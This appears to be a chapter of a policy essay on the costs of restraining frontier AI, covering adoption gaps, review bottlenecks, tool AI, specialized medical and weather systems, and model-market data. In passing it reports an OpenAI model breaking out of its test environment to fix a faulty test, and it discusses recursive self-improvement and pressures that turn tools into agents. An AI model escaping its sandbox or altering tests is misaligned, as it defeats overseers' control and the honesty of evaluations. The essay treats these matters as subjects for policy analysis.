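*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling, within a year, their merged *pull requests* (bundles of code changes that a colleague normally reviews). The company paid for AI tools without limits and encouraged experiments. By the tenth month, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21 a month to 44. The paper compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Its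 cautious estimate is that AI accounts for a 46% rise. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI. The rest built up with use, and light users gained nothing.

Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12% and statistically uncertain. Hospitals' records systems may be decades old, so hospitals should probably expect gains closer to 12%.

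Meanwhile, reviewers at the company had twice as much to read. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Developers reversed no more changes than before. This is weak evidence that AI labor can relieve the review bottleneck it creates, because a lenient reviewer can let through faults that nobody notices for months, and the humans who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment.

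AI developers' open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations. Humans reviewed about 80% of these organizations' pull requests that had no trace of AI. Among "fleet operators", a heavily automated group of contributors, the rate of human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

Outside software, many projects stall before there is any output to check. Wan and colleagues identify privacy and proprietary systems as the main obstacles to saving more time, apart from tasks no chatbot can do, such as lifting a patient. Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic add legal limits and the need for human verification. Their example is authorizing drug refills, which they have never seen Claude do, although it was marked as fully feasible in the 2023 ratings.

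Costa (2026), in *The Deployment Wall*, divides the obstacles into six hurdles: choosing a model, integration, governance, redesign of work, adoption by staff, and a measurable result. Costa works for an IT services company and intends the scheme only as an illustration. If 60% of projects clear each hurdle, fewer than 5% clear all six. Raising the success rate to 90% for integration alone increases that share to 7%, while raising it to 80% for every hurdle increases the share to 26%. AI labor that only writes connecting code would therefore help much less than one would expect from its speed.

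Some uses of AI are also too small to justify the expense. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery where five bakers, each costing $48,000 a year, spend about 6% of their time inspecting ingredients. A camera system could save at most about $14,000 a year, which doesn't cover the cost of adapting one to the bakery. By the same reasoning, automation was worthwhile for only 23% of the work that computer vision could affect, measured by pay. If suppliers sold each system to a whole industry, the share could reach 88%. The calculation uses 2022 wages and covers vision systems that engineers must customize for each job. General models need less customizing, and if AI does most of what remains, automation should become worthwhile for many more small users. This is probably the best economic reason to expect AI labor to narrow the gap.

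### Practice or better models?

The company that He and colleagues studied went through three major releases of Claude. None of the releases clearly widened the gap in output between developers who used AI and those who didn't, but the users' output did rise the more they had used AI. This is encouraging for restraint because people can keep practicing during a pause. But the estimates are imprecise, with only 36 developers still working without AI after the last release, and the method would miss any improvement that reached everyone at once.

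Demirer and colleagues attribute more of the gains to the technology. In their data, autocomplete raised the number of recorded changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding unattended agents brought it to 180%. The timing of the effects also followed major model launches. Better software around the models explains part of the increase, but if a pause had begun in the autocomplete years, developers would probably have missed most of the later gains.

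The company's experience also counts against the worked example's assumption that each new model sets people's use back to 25%, which favored restraint. The company's developers switched AI tools and went through three releases, yet their average gain rose from 32% three months after adoption to 41% after nine months. At least in software, people seem to carry over much of what they have learned.

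### What AI labor can do

Suppose the ten hospitals want their present model to draft discharge summaries. A coding agent could write the program that fetches a patient's notes, test results and prescriptions, and returns the draft to the records system. Companies already use agents for similar work. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents. This answer was most common in technology and healthcare. But a privacy officer has to give the agent permission to read the records, and often the company that sold the hospital its records system does too.

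The agent could then write the scaffolding: a rule that the model looks up allergies before it lists drugs, a stored list of the ward's abbreviations, and a second pass that compares the draft with the notes. Anthropic's June Economic Index (2026) offers some evidence that this layer matters. It rated, on a five-point scale, how much Claude decided for itself. The same model, Claude Sonnet, scored 0.26 points higher in Claude Code, which can edit files and run commands, than in Anthropic's chat products. The difference was clearest for blog posts, where the median one took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat products and a single prompt in Claude Code. These figures measure delegation, not the quality of the posts, and the people who choose Claude Code may simply be more willing to delegate.

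Next, the hospitals need to know how often the drafts are wrong. An agent could collect old cases, remove the summaries that doctors wrote, have the model draft new ones and list the differences. AI can make such tests cheaply. Wan and colleagues spent less than $1,000 producing their test questions, many of them written by language models. They estimate that the questions in OpenAI's GDPval, which came from experienced workers, cost more than $500,000. Models ranked in a broadly similar order on both sets, with an average correlation of 0.67, but the cheaper questions were simpler and less like finished professional work. A hospital would still want doctors to write the test cases where a mistake could kill someone.

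If the drafts aren't good enough, the hospitals could *fine-tune* the model by training it a little further on approved summaries. They could also *distill* it by training a small, cheap model to imitate the large one on this job. Or they could *route* the work, sending routine letters to the cheap model and difficult cases to the best one. Jobs differ a lot in how much computation they need: in Anthropic's June data, building an app took at least 15 times as many tokens as a typical explanation. Lower running costs would help, because one in five respondents to McKinsey's survey said these costs had limited their organization's use of AI.

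The remaining part is the ward's routine, which covers who reads the draft, when they read it, and what the doctor does with the time saved. AI can describe the present routine and suggest a better one, but managers have to decide whether to adopt it and staff have to follow it. Staff also need practice using the AI. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that people get better results the longer they have used Claude, though this may be partly because people who got poor results stopped using it.

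### When a machine can check the work

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, for instance that it never reads memory it shouldn't. The method is powerful, but even experts find the proofs slow to write and easy to get wrong, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, notes that the expense keeps formal verification out of most software that people run. Engineers therefore left a large amount of useful work undone, even though they knew how to do it.

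The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Recent language models can speed up this work, as Yao also notes. A model may have to fix bugs along the way, because nobody can prove that a program has a property it lacks.

This kind of work suits AI labor because a separate program, the proof checker, accepts or rejects each proof. If it rejects one, the model can try again without a human reading thousands of lines to find the mistake. This mostly removes the review bottleneck that limits ordinary programming, but someone still has to decide which property to prove. A proof that a program never crashes from a memory error, for instance, doesn't establish that the program does everything its users want.

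Scaffolding helped Claude complete a very long mathematical proof. DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, helped build Prove2Me, a platform that organizes a mathematical project as a tree of smaller statements, tracks their dependencies, and lets many agents and people work on them at once. Using it, Claude produced the first computer-verified proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems in the final version. When Galois tested an earlier Claude, it could complete many difficult steps but needed a human "project manager" for the proof as a whole. Prove2Me took over some of that management, but Claude itself had also improved, so the result was not due to the platform alone.

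Few jobs have a checker this reliable. Tests catch many errors in ordinary code, but not all, and a doctor still has to read a discharge summary to check it.

### The same ability for less

Some of the gap closes because developers need less compute to reproduce existing abilities. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much training compute a model needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, after correcting for guessing. The requirement fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

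The threshold is low, and models had already passed it by January 2023. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which grew about 5,000-fold for the top models. Roughly, better methods reduced the compute needed for existing abilities, while more compute produced new ones. If that pattern holds, it suits restraint well, because a limit on the largest training runs would block the main source of frontier progress but let much of the progress in efficiency continue. However, the calculation includes only the compute for a model's own training. Small models can learn from a large model's output, so some of their efficiency depends on someone having trained the large one. During a long pause, developers would run out of better large models to use in this way.

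Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that cheap models will approach the best ones even if spending at the frontier keeps growing. They use a standard formula for a model's *loss*, its error in predicting text, after training with compute $C$:

$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7.$$

Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before, and no amount brings it below 1.7. If one developer spends $1,000 on every model while a leader's spending grows 3.6-fold a year, the leader's advantage peaks a little over three years after $1,000 was a leading budget, and then shrinks. This assumes that both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. People who only run models catch up sooner, because the price of a given level of performance falls ninefold a year even by the slowest estimate that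 Gundlach and colleagues cite.

If this theory is right, a long pause would forgo models only slightly better than the cheap ones people will have anyway. The evidence is mixed. The gap in exam scores between the best models and those in a fixed price range has narrowed, but comparisons of models by size are inconclusive. The theory also covers only models that imitate human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure about models that learn by practice or from their own output, which could acquire skills that no human text contains. Developers now rely heavily on such training, and METR's time horizons have been growing faster, so it would be risky to plan a pause on the assumption that frontier progress will level off.

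### When fuller use makes AI more capable

Making an ability cheaper usually makes more ability affordable too. Brookings points out that more performance at the same cost and the same performance at a lower cost are the same kind of progress, described in two ways. If running a model becomes ten times cheaper, users can keep the saving or let the model work ten times as long and try many more solutions.

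Gundlach and colleagues consider a simple hypothesis about how much the extra work helps, in which inference compute replaces training compute one for one. A model with half the training and twice the inference then performs equally well, so performance depends on the product

$$C_{\text{training}} \times C_{\text{inference}}.$$

Suppose an agreement freezes training at today's level, and users run the existing models with nine times as much compute. If compute used to run a model substitutes one-for-one for training, they would get the performance of a model with nine times as much training. The substitution can't work this well for every task, because running a model for longer doesn't supply facts it never learned. Even so, AI could become more capable during a training freeze.

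Scaffolding has the same effect. A system that divides a proof among many agents and tracks their progress could, with some changes, divide up a search for weaknesses in a power company's software. Verification already comes close to such a search, because a bug a model finds while working on a proof may be one an attacker could exploit. Fine-tuning can likewise teach a model about discharge summaries or pathogens. Such improvements lower the measured cost of restraint because people get more from AI during the pause, but the pause protects people less if the improvements also make dangerous tasks easier.

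Software development is the most worrying case for supporters of restraint. Coding agents that help a hospital's IT department can also help an AI company write the code for its next model. The falling review rates in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* come from AI projects, where at least 17% of pull requests now show traces of AI. Using existing models more fully inside AI companies could therefore contribute to recursive self-improvement, which Millidge's selective pause is meant to stop.

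A rule based only on the underlying model would treat all these cases alike. It would be better to judge the complete system by what it can do outside its intended job. Access to patient records makes a model far more useful to a hospital without making it better at attacking a power grid, while a general platform for coordinating agents could help with both. Evaluators would have to test models with their tools and ample inference compute, and repeat the tests as the tools improve.

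Unfortunately, AI labor helps least with the safest adoption work. Hospitals need trained nurses, new routines and permission to use records, all of which depend on people's decisions. AI labor helps most with writing and testing software, which is also the work most useful to AI developers. A government that wanted to use AI labor to lower the cost of restraint would have to direct much of it to places like the ten hospitals, where progress is slower and software firms have less reason to start.

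## Can specialized systems supply the benefits expected from frontier models?

The ten hospitals could improve their breast screening by buying a program that only reads mammograms, without changing their language model. If programs like this could provide most of what people want from AI, people would give up little by stopping at the present frontier. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that such programs could. Aguirre, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

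### Tool AI

Aguirre describes AI systems by their autonomy (how far they act without a human), their generality (how many kinds of task they cover) and their intelligence (how well they do those tasks). A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but it is neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, is extremely capable at one game. Aguirre sees the great danger in systems that combine all three properties at or above the level of the best humans, because they could replace people wholesale and nobody could reliably control them. *Tool AI* is any system without this combination. Aguirre would enforce the boundary with hard caps on the compute used to train and run models, strict liability for anyone who combines the three properties, and lighter rules for limited systems.

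In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre writes that "we may lose surprisingly little" through restraint. People have barely begun to use the systems they already have. Many of the best programs for speech, images and scientific prediction are narrow. Training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. With tools like these, biologists and chemists could do much of what others expect from large numbers of genius-level AI systems.

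Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer to arrive and calls this a real drawback. He argues that if some large benefit turns out to need more powerful AI, people can build that AI later, once it is safe, and "almost everyone" will still enjoy the benefit. This is fair for a short delay, but at 60 million deaths a year, roughly 600 million people would die during a ten-year wait and miss the benefit.

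Aguirre's boundary may also exclude some tools that people already use. In March 2025, Aguirre thought tools were probably manageable if they stayed comparable to the best systems of the day. A coding agent of late 2026 that works unattended for hours is general, capable and fairly autonomous. A strict tool-AI rule could therefore force a software firm to give up some of its present agents, while a halt at today's frontier would let it keep them.

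### What specialized systems have achieved

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, the strongest evidence of benefit on perceptual tasks comes from breast screening and colonoscopy. The largest result comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software first scored each examination for risk. One radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, with the software helping them find suspicious areas. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software is a convolutional neural network, a type of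 program suited to images.

The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes a trial in which screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, while radiologists did 44% less reading. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared. The trial's main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. This result is consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial shows that AI support is not much worse on this measure, but not whether it is better.

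*Sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI support. The AI figure is the 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, divided by the sum of those and the 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000. Some caution is warranted, because AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only 0.21 per 1,000. Two random groups of this size should have had about the same number of tumors, so most of the extra cancers found would probably have stayed hidden past the end of the follow-up, and a few might never have caused harm. The position paper is more optimistic because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues report no figures on deaths.

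Even on a cautious reading, the hospitals would get screening that is at least about as good, with 44% less reading time for their radiologists. They could have this during a pause, since the trial did not rely on frontier language models. It began in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out.

Specialized systems also face the adoption gap, because they still need work to fit them to their users. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography program in Britain. On 115,973 old mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up, the program caught 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first radiologist, and raised slightly more false alarms. When it then ran at 12 sites, the score at which it flagged a mammogram had to be reset because the new images differed from the old ones.

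Specialized AI has also improved weather forecasting. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one. The center reported that the AI model was up to 20% better on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, while using about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The model learned from decades of past weather that the center had reconstructed with its physics-based system. Few other fields have a comparable record for training a model.

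Medicine would bring the largest benefits, but the evidence there is much weaker. The drug company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from target to preclinical candidate took roughly 18 months. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the Phase IIa trial that followed, in which 71 patients received one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. According to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, the volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by 98.4 milliliters in the 60-milligram group and fell by 20.3 milliliters in the placebo group. The difference is promising, but each group had only about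 18 people. The investigators, quoted in AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*, called for longer and larger trials.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient in a Phase III trial of rentosertib had taken the drug. The trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, with results due in December 2029, according to Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026). Insilico's Alex Zhavoronkov told reporters that once a company has a candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". An AI that invented rentosertib in an afternoon would have saved at most 18 months, while this trial alone takes more than three years.

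A pause of a year or two would deprive patients of almost no new drugs while it lasted, because any drug that could reach them by then is already in trials. They would lose out later if frontier models would have found more or better candidates. Better candidates matter a great deal because most drugs fail in trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reports that no AI-discovered drug had full approval in the United States by October, and cites official figures showing that about a third of drugs pass Phase II and 25–30% pass Phase III. At those rates, only about one in ten or twelve passes both. An AI that doubled that share would be worth far more than one that designed molecules instantly, but nobody yet knows whether a specialized system could do it.

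### What general models have discovered

General models have recently made discoveries that no specialized system was built to make. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

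In the same month, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them.

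The disputes matter for judging the agents' benefit, as well as for credit. If human researchers were close to the same results, a world without the agents would have had them only months later. Neither discovery has a measured practical benefit so far, and in early October nobody knew what the enzymes do. The mammography program, by contrast, has already saved radiologists' time. Both discoveries came from existing models, and a halt now would not take those models away, so the discoveries count against restraint only as a sign of what the next models might find.

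Mathematics allows a rough comparison between specialized and general systems. Two specialized systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was enough for a silver medal, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days. A year later, a version of Gemini, Google's general model, solved five of six in ordinary language within the contest's four and a half hours. The two contests set different problems, and Gemini had extra training in mathematics. Still, the general model did better in a field where one might have expected specialized systems to have the advantage, because a program can check every proof.

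Narrow systems seem to do best when the input always has the same form, the answer is a score or a shape, and there are large datasets of correct answers. Because such a system does only one thing, a hospital can also measure its errors fairly completely before using it. General models do better when nobody can list the steps in advance. A proof may need an idea from another branch of mathematics, and a search for new enzymes requires code, knowledge of the literature, and judgment about which unexpected results to pursue. Some seemingly narrow tasks also require broad knowledge. Aguirre concedes that self-driving cars, for example, need to know a lot about the world to drive safely.

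For the ten hospitals, this means using a specialized program for mammograms and a general model for discharge summaries and difficult diagnoses. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes a similar distinction between perceptual tasks and open-ended clinical reasoning. Much of what people hope frontier AI will do is open-ended work, so today's narrow systems can do only part of it.

### Would a model devoted to biology be far better at it?

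Developers could try to supply more of the benefits expected from frontier models by building much larger specialized models. Millidge, who proposes a selective pause that would ban only work leading to recursive self-improvement, imagines spending a frontier model's entire compute and data budget on biology. Millidge guesses that this would make the model 10 to 100 times more capable in biology, and thinks it very unlikely to become good at AI research by accident, but offers no experiment to support either conjecture.

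A factor of 10 to 100 also needs a unit, and training effort is a reasonable one. If 1% of a general model's training concerns biology, spending everything on biology gives it 100 times as much, and if the share is 10%, it gets ten times as much. This counts other training as useless for biology, which is unlikely, since a model that has learned chemistry, statistics and English has a head start. Let $s$ be the share of training on biology, and let $\tau$ be the value of a unit of other training for biology, where a unit of biology training has value 1. Concentrating the budget then multiplies the effective amount of biology training by

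$$G = \frac{1}{s + \tau(1-s)}.$$

With $s$ at 1% and no transfer, $G$ is 100. $G$ falls to about 17 if other training is worth 5% as much as biology training, and to about 5 if it is worth 20% as much.

Results would improve even less, and a hundredfold budget would be unlikely to produce a hundred times as many cures. In the formula that Gundlach and colleagues use for text prediction, 100 times as much compute roughly halves the part of the error that training can remove, and 17 times as much reduces it by about a third. Biology may follow a different curve, though, and a modest fall in error can make a useless prediction useful.

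This transfer also matters for safety. If a unit of biology training is worth 5% of a unit of training in AI research, a model trained purely on biology is about as well prepared for AI research as one trained directly on it with 5% of the budget. Both of Millidge's claims are therefore stronger if transfer is low and weaker if it is high. In a middle case, general text and code help a lot with biology, but protein sequences hardly help with programming. The biology model would then be safe in this respect but not much better at biology than a general model.

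The evidence on transfer is mixed. In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. Drexler's 2023 follow-up, *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, acknowledges that language models instead gave developers one general technology that could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. Developers then adapted it to particular jobs, which made it cheaper and improved its performance on those jobs. In Drexler's words, "Generality facilitates specialization." Gemini's result at the Olympiad fits this pattern, but AlphaFold doesn't, because it reached its accuracy on proteins without general language training.

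AlphaFold also gives a reason to doubt that a huge budget would help as much as Millidge thinks. If it needed so little compute, a shortage of good experimental data may limit progress more than a shortage of chips. A developer could pay for more experiments, but more compute would not make cells grow faster.

Aguirre suggests splitting a fixed compute budget evenly between general training and training in one field. With $s$ at 1% and $\tau$ at 5%, the model would get about nine times as much effective biology training as an ordinary general model, compared with 17 times for a pure specialist. By Gundlach's formula, halving the general training raises the removable error by only about 11%. So if a cap held the total budget at today's level, the model would be slightly worse than today's best at most things and much better at biology. This is probably the most promising design for getting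 new benefits without a more capable general model, as long as the field is not AI research.

### Do tools stay tools?

People may turn a tool that works well into an agent. Holden Karnofsky, an early proponent of tool AI, distinguished a tool, which calculates the best action and shows it to the user, from an agent, which calculates the action and carries it out. A navigation app that displays a route is a tool. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that two pressures push people from tools to agents.

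One pressure is economic and comes from the same review bottleneck that slows software teams. If a human reviewer causes half the delay in a trading decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of the whole process. In chess, teams of a human and a program did well for some years, but as programs improved, human mistakes began to lose games, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings. Gwern adds that customers want the outcome more than the advice, and would prefer, for example, to reach a destination without driving.

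Gwern also argues that agents learn better, because an agent can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. A medical trial that researchers can stop as soon as the answer is clear, for example, may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-length trial needs. There is also a short proof that an agent with enough experience should do at least as well as the corresponding tool, since it can always refrain from acting.

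The proof establishes the direction of the difference but not its size. A mammography program receives one set of images and returns a score, so the freedom to act would add little, while an AI that designs drugs could gain a great deal from choosing its own experiments. Gwern's economic argument applies even to mammography. A 44% cut in readings implies that about 88% of the examinations in the Swedish trial had one reader instead of two. Radiologists saved time because the software decided which women needed a second reader.

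Training may add to the pressure. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that warns against building superintelligence, argues that developers make models more driven whenever they make them more effective. It cites o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. The argument concerns general models that learn to solve hard problems, and it applies poorly to a network trained only on images of breast tissue.

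*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offers a way to accept much of Gwern's argument and still avoid a single powerful agent. In its model, called Comprehensive AI Services, general ability comes from a large collection of services, including one that develops new services. At the hospitals, one program might read mammograms, another check drug interactions and a third draft letters, while doctors decide what to do with the results. Some services could act on their own within a limited task and time. Gwern's arguments are reasons to let services act, but they don't require merging the services into one system with its own long-term goals.

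Drexler had argued that a single general system would be harder to build than a collection of services, but conceded in 2023 that language models significantly undercut this argument too. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents are more valuable, but thought their development likely. Aguirre hopes that compute caps would shift developers back toward combining smaller models, because they couldn't simply train a bigger one.

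Modularity also does not prevent recursive self-improvement. Drexler expects collections of specialized tools to automate AI research, and considers this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. None of these tools needs to be an agent for this to happen. A government that relied on specialized services for restraint would therefore have to exclude those that develop AI, which may be the ones developers want most.

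General models' lead in open-ended work and the saving from removing a human reader both support Carlsmith's guess that the trade-offs of tool AI will "bite harder" than Aguirre hopes. In a footnote to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith treats tool AI as a temporary measure. Making it permanent would require permanent enforcement, which would be difficult and possibly dangerous, and giving up the main benefits of superintelligence forever could itself be a catastrophe. Specialized systems therefore only have to make a wait of some years tolerable, rather than match everything a frontier model could ever do. Better screening, better forecasts and a steady supply of drug candidates go some way toward that.

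### Can specialized systems advance while general models stand still?

The argument for restraint also assumes that work on specialized systems won't advance general models. The mammography program nearly meets this condition because it is small, it works without a language model, and better tumor detection doesn't help a model write code. A frontier-sized biology model would be much harder to separate from general AI development. It would need a similar number of the same kind of chips as a general training run, and its owner could switch them to a general model when restraint ended, or secretly before then. Specialized systems on the scale of AlphaFold avoid most of this problem because they use little compute.

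Methods developed for specialized systems can spread to general ones even when chips don't spread. Drexler's 2019 report uses language translation as its example of a safe service that might become superintelligent. Researchers had developed *attention*, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, largely to improve translation. In 2017 a Google team working on translation built the transformer, a network based on attention. It became the basis of the GPT models and most of their rivals. A 2016 ban on general AI that exempted translation would have allowed the method that made today's models possible, and hardly anybody would have objected to the exemption at the time.

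Specialized systems can also depend on general models. During a pause, systems that developers had fine-tuned or distilled from a general model could keep improving with data from their own fields, but the underlying model would become outdated. Narrow networks trained from scratch on mammograms, proteins or weather records would not have this problem. A hospital that expects a long pause should probably consider which kind of system it is buying.

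Misuse is a more serious problem. A program that scores molecules for toxicity so that chemists can discard the poisonous ones can just as easily help someone find the most poisonous. Millidge accepts that somebody could use a powerful biology model to make viruses, but he considers this an ordinary danger of technology, like the spread of knowledge through search engines, and expects existing laws and institutions to handle it. This view is hard to defend for a model 10 or 100 times more capable in biology than today's. A search engine finds what others have published, whereas such a model would be valuable precisely because it could design things that nobody has made.

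If biology models tripled the background risk to civilization in Carlsmith's calculation, safety research would have to make roughly three times as much progress each year to justify the delay. Aguirre would restrict the public release of powerful models, because anyone who can download a model can usually remove its safeguards. A company could instead run a biology model on its own computers, check who its users are and refuse some requests. The company would then also decide which of the world's laboratories get the tools that Aguirre wants researchers to have.

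## Do buyers stay with existing models or move to the newest?

A developer could afford to hold back if its customers kept paying for a model after a rival had released a better one. The most detailed evidence on this comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Most of its customers build applications. They pay the model developer's posted price plus a small fee, and can switch models by changing one string in their code.

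### How quickly a model loses its place

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reconstructs OpenRouter's weekly sales from archived copies of its web pages, covering 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. Each version is a fixed set of trained numbers, so it answers a question today exactly as it did when it was released. If customers leave it, the likely reason is that something better has come along.

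A version's revenue is calculated as the tokens it processed times its posted price, and its revenue share is its portion of all paid revenue on the platform. A version counts as "frontier" if it ranked in the top tenth for capability when it arrived. The decline is measured from the version's fourth week, since customers need time to connect to a new model. The median frontier version lost half of its revenue share in the next 12 weeks, three quarters in 20 weeks, and 96% in a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80% of paid revenue in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, though its price did not change.

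Older versions lost much less revenue than market share, because the market grew. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. Versions still on sale at the end of that year had kept roughly a twelfth of their share, so the median version earned only 8% less than it had at the start. That figure probably understates the decline, because it covers only the 28 versions still on sale, and under another reasonable definition of "frontier" the drop is 39%. OpenRouter also grew much faster than the big developers did. If its paid revenue had grown only as fast as the total revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67–78%.

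Buyers also leave much faster in some kinds of work than in others:

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Weeks for a frontier version to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 9 |
| Technology | 21.7% | 14 |
| Science | 10.3% | 15 |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 29 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 |
| Translation | 0.9% | no decline |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 |

In 2026, versions more than a year old processed 12% of the tokens for translation and 0.2% of those for programming. Older versions may keep a larger share of translation because newer ones add little once the translations are good enough. But customers were still adopting new versions for translation through most of the first year, so some of the decline in the use of older versions may come later. The health figure is encouraging, but it may not apply to the ten hospitals because it covers less than 1% of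 the traffic on a platform for application builders.

When a frontier version lost share, about four fifths of the loss went to newer versions from other developers, and between a tenth and a third went to the developer's own newer versions. Competitors' price cuts accounted for almost none of it. Zhang and colleagues had to infer this from which models gained share, because the timing of releases provides very little evidence. A leading model faces a new rival of similar or better capability more than once every two weeks. In the rare four-week periods without one, shares still fell by about 21%, compared with 23% after a rival's release. The declines could be similar because customers were still moving to models released the month before. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the response to a change in the alternatives takes five and a half weeks to appear.

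In data on 277 applications, old model versions declined because individual applications replaced them, not because the applications that used them lost business. The median frontier version was among an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching the platform. These buyers, at least, don't seem to stay satisfied with an older model for long once a better one is available.

### One developer pausing, or all of them

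A *logit model*, a standard economic model of how people choose between products, explains why the decline is so steep. Give each version $i$ an appeal $u_i$ that rises with its capability $K_i$ and falls with its price $p_i$:

$$u_i = \theta K_i - \lambda \ln p_i.$$

The number $\theta$ measures how much buyers care about capability, and $\lambda$ how much they care about price. The version's share of the market is then

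$$s_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_m e^{u_m}},$$

where the sum runs over all the alternatives, including version $i$ itself. Zhang and colleagues measure capability in standard deviations across models and put $\theta$ at 2.74. One extra unit of capability therefore multiplies a version's share, relative to a rival's, by $e^{2.74}$, or about 15. Two equally good models at the same price would split the market evenly. If one of them improved by a unit, the other would be left with about 6%.

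To see what happens to a version that stands still, take logarithms, which gives $\ln s_i = u_i - \ln \sum_m e^{u_m}$. With the version's own capability and price fixed, $u_i$ doesn't move, and any change in its share comes from the sum. If rivals keep their prices constant too, the rate of change is

$$\frac{d \ln s_i}{dt} = -\theta \sum_{m \neq i} s_m g_m,$$

where $g_m$ is the rate at which rival $m$'s capability grows. So the version loses share at a rate equal to buyers' sensitivity to capability times the capability growth of its rivals, with each rival weighted by its market share.

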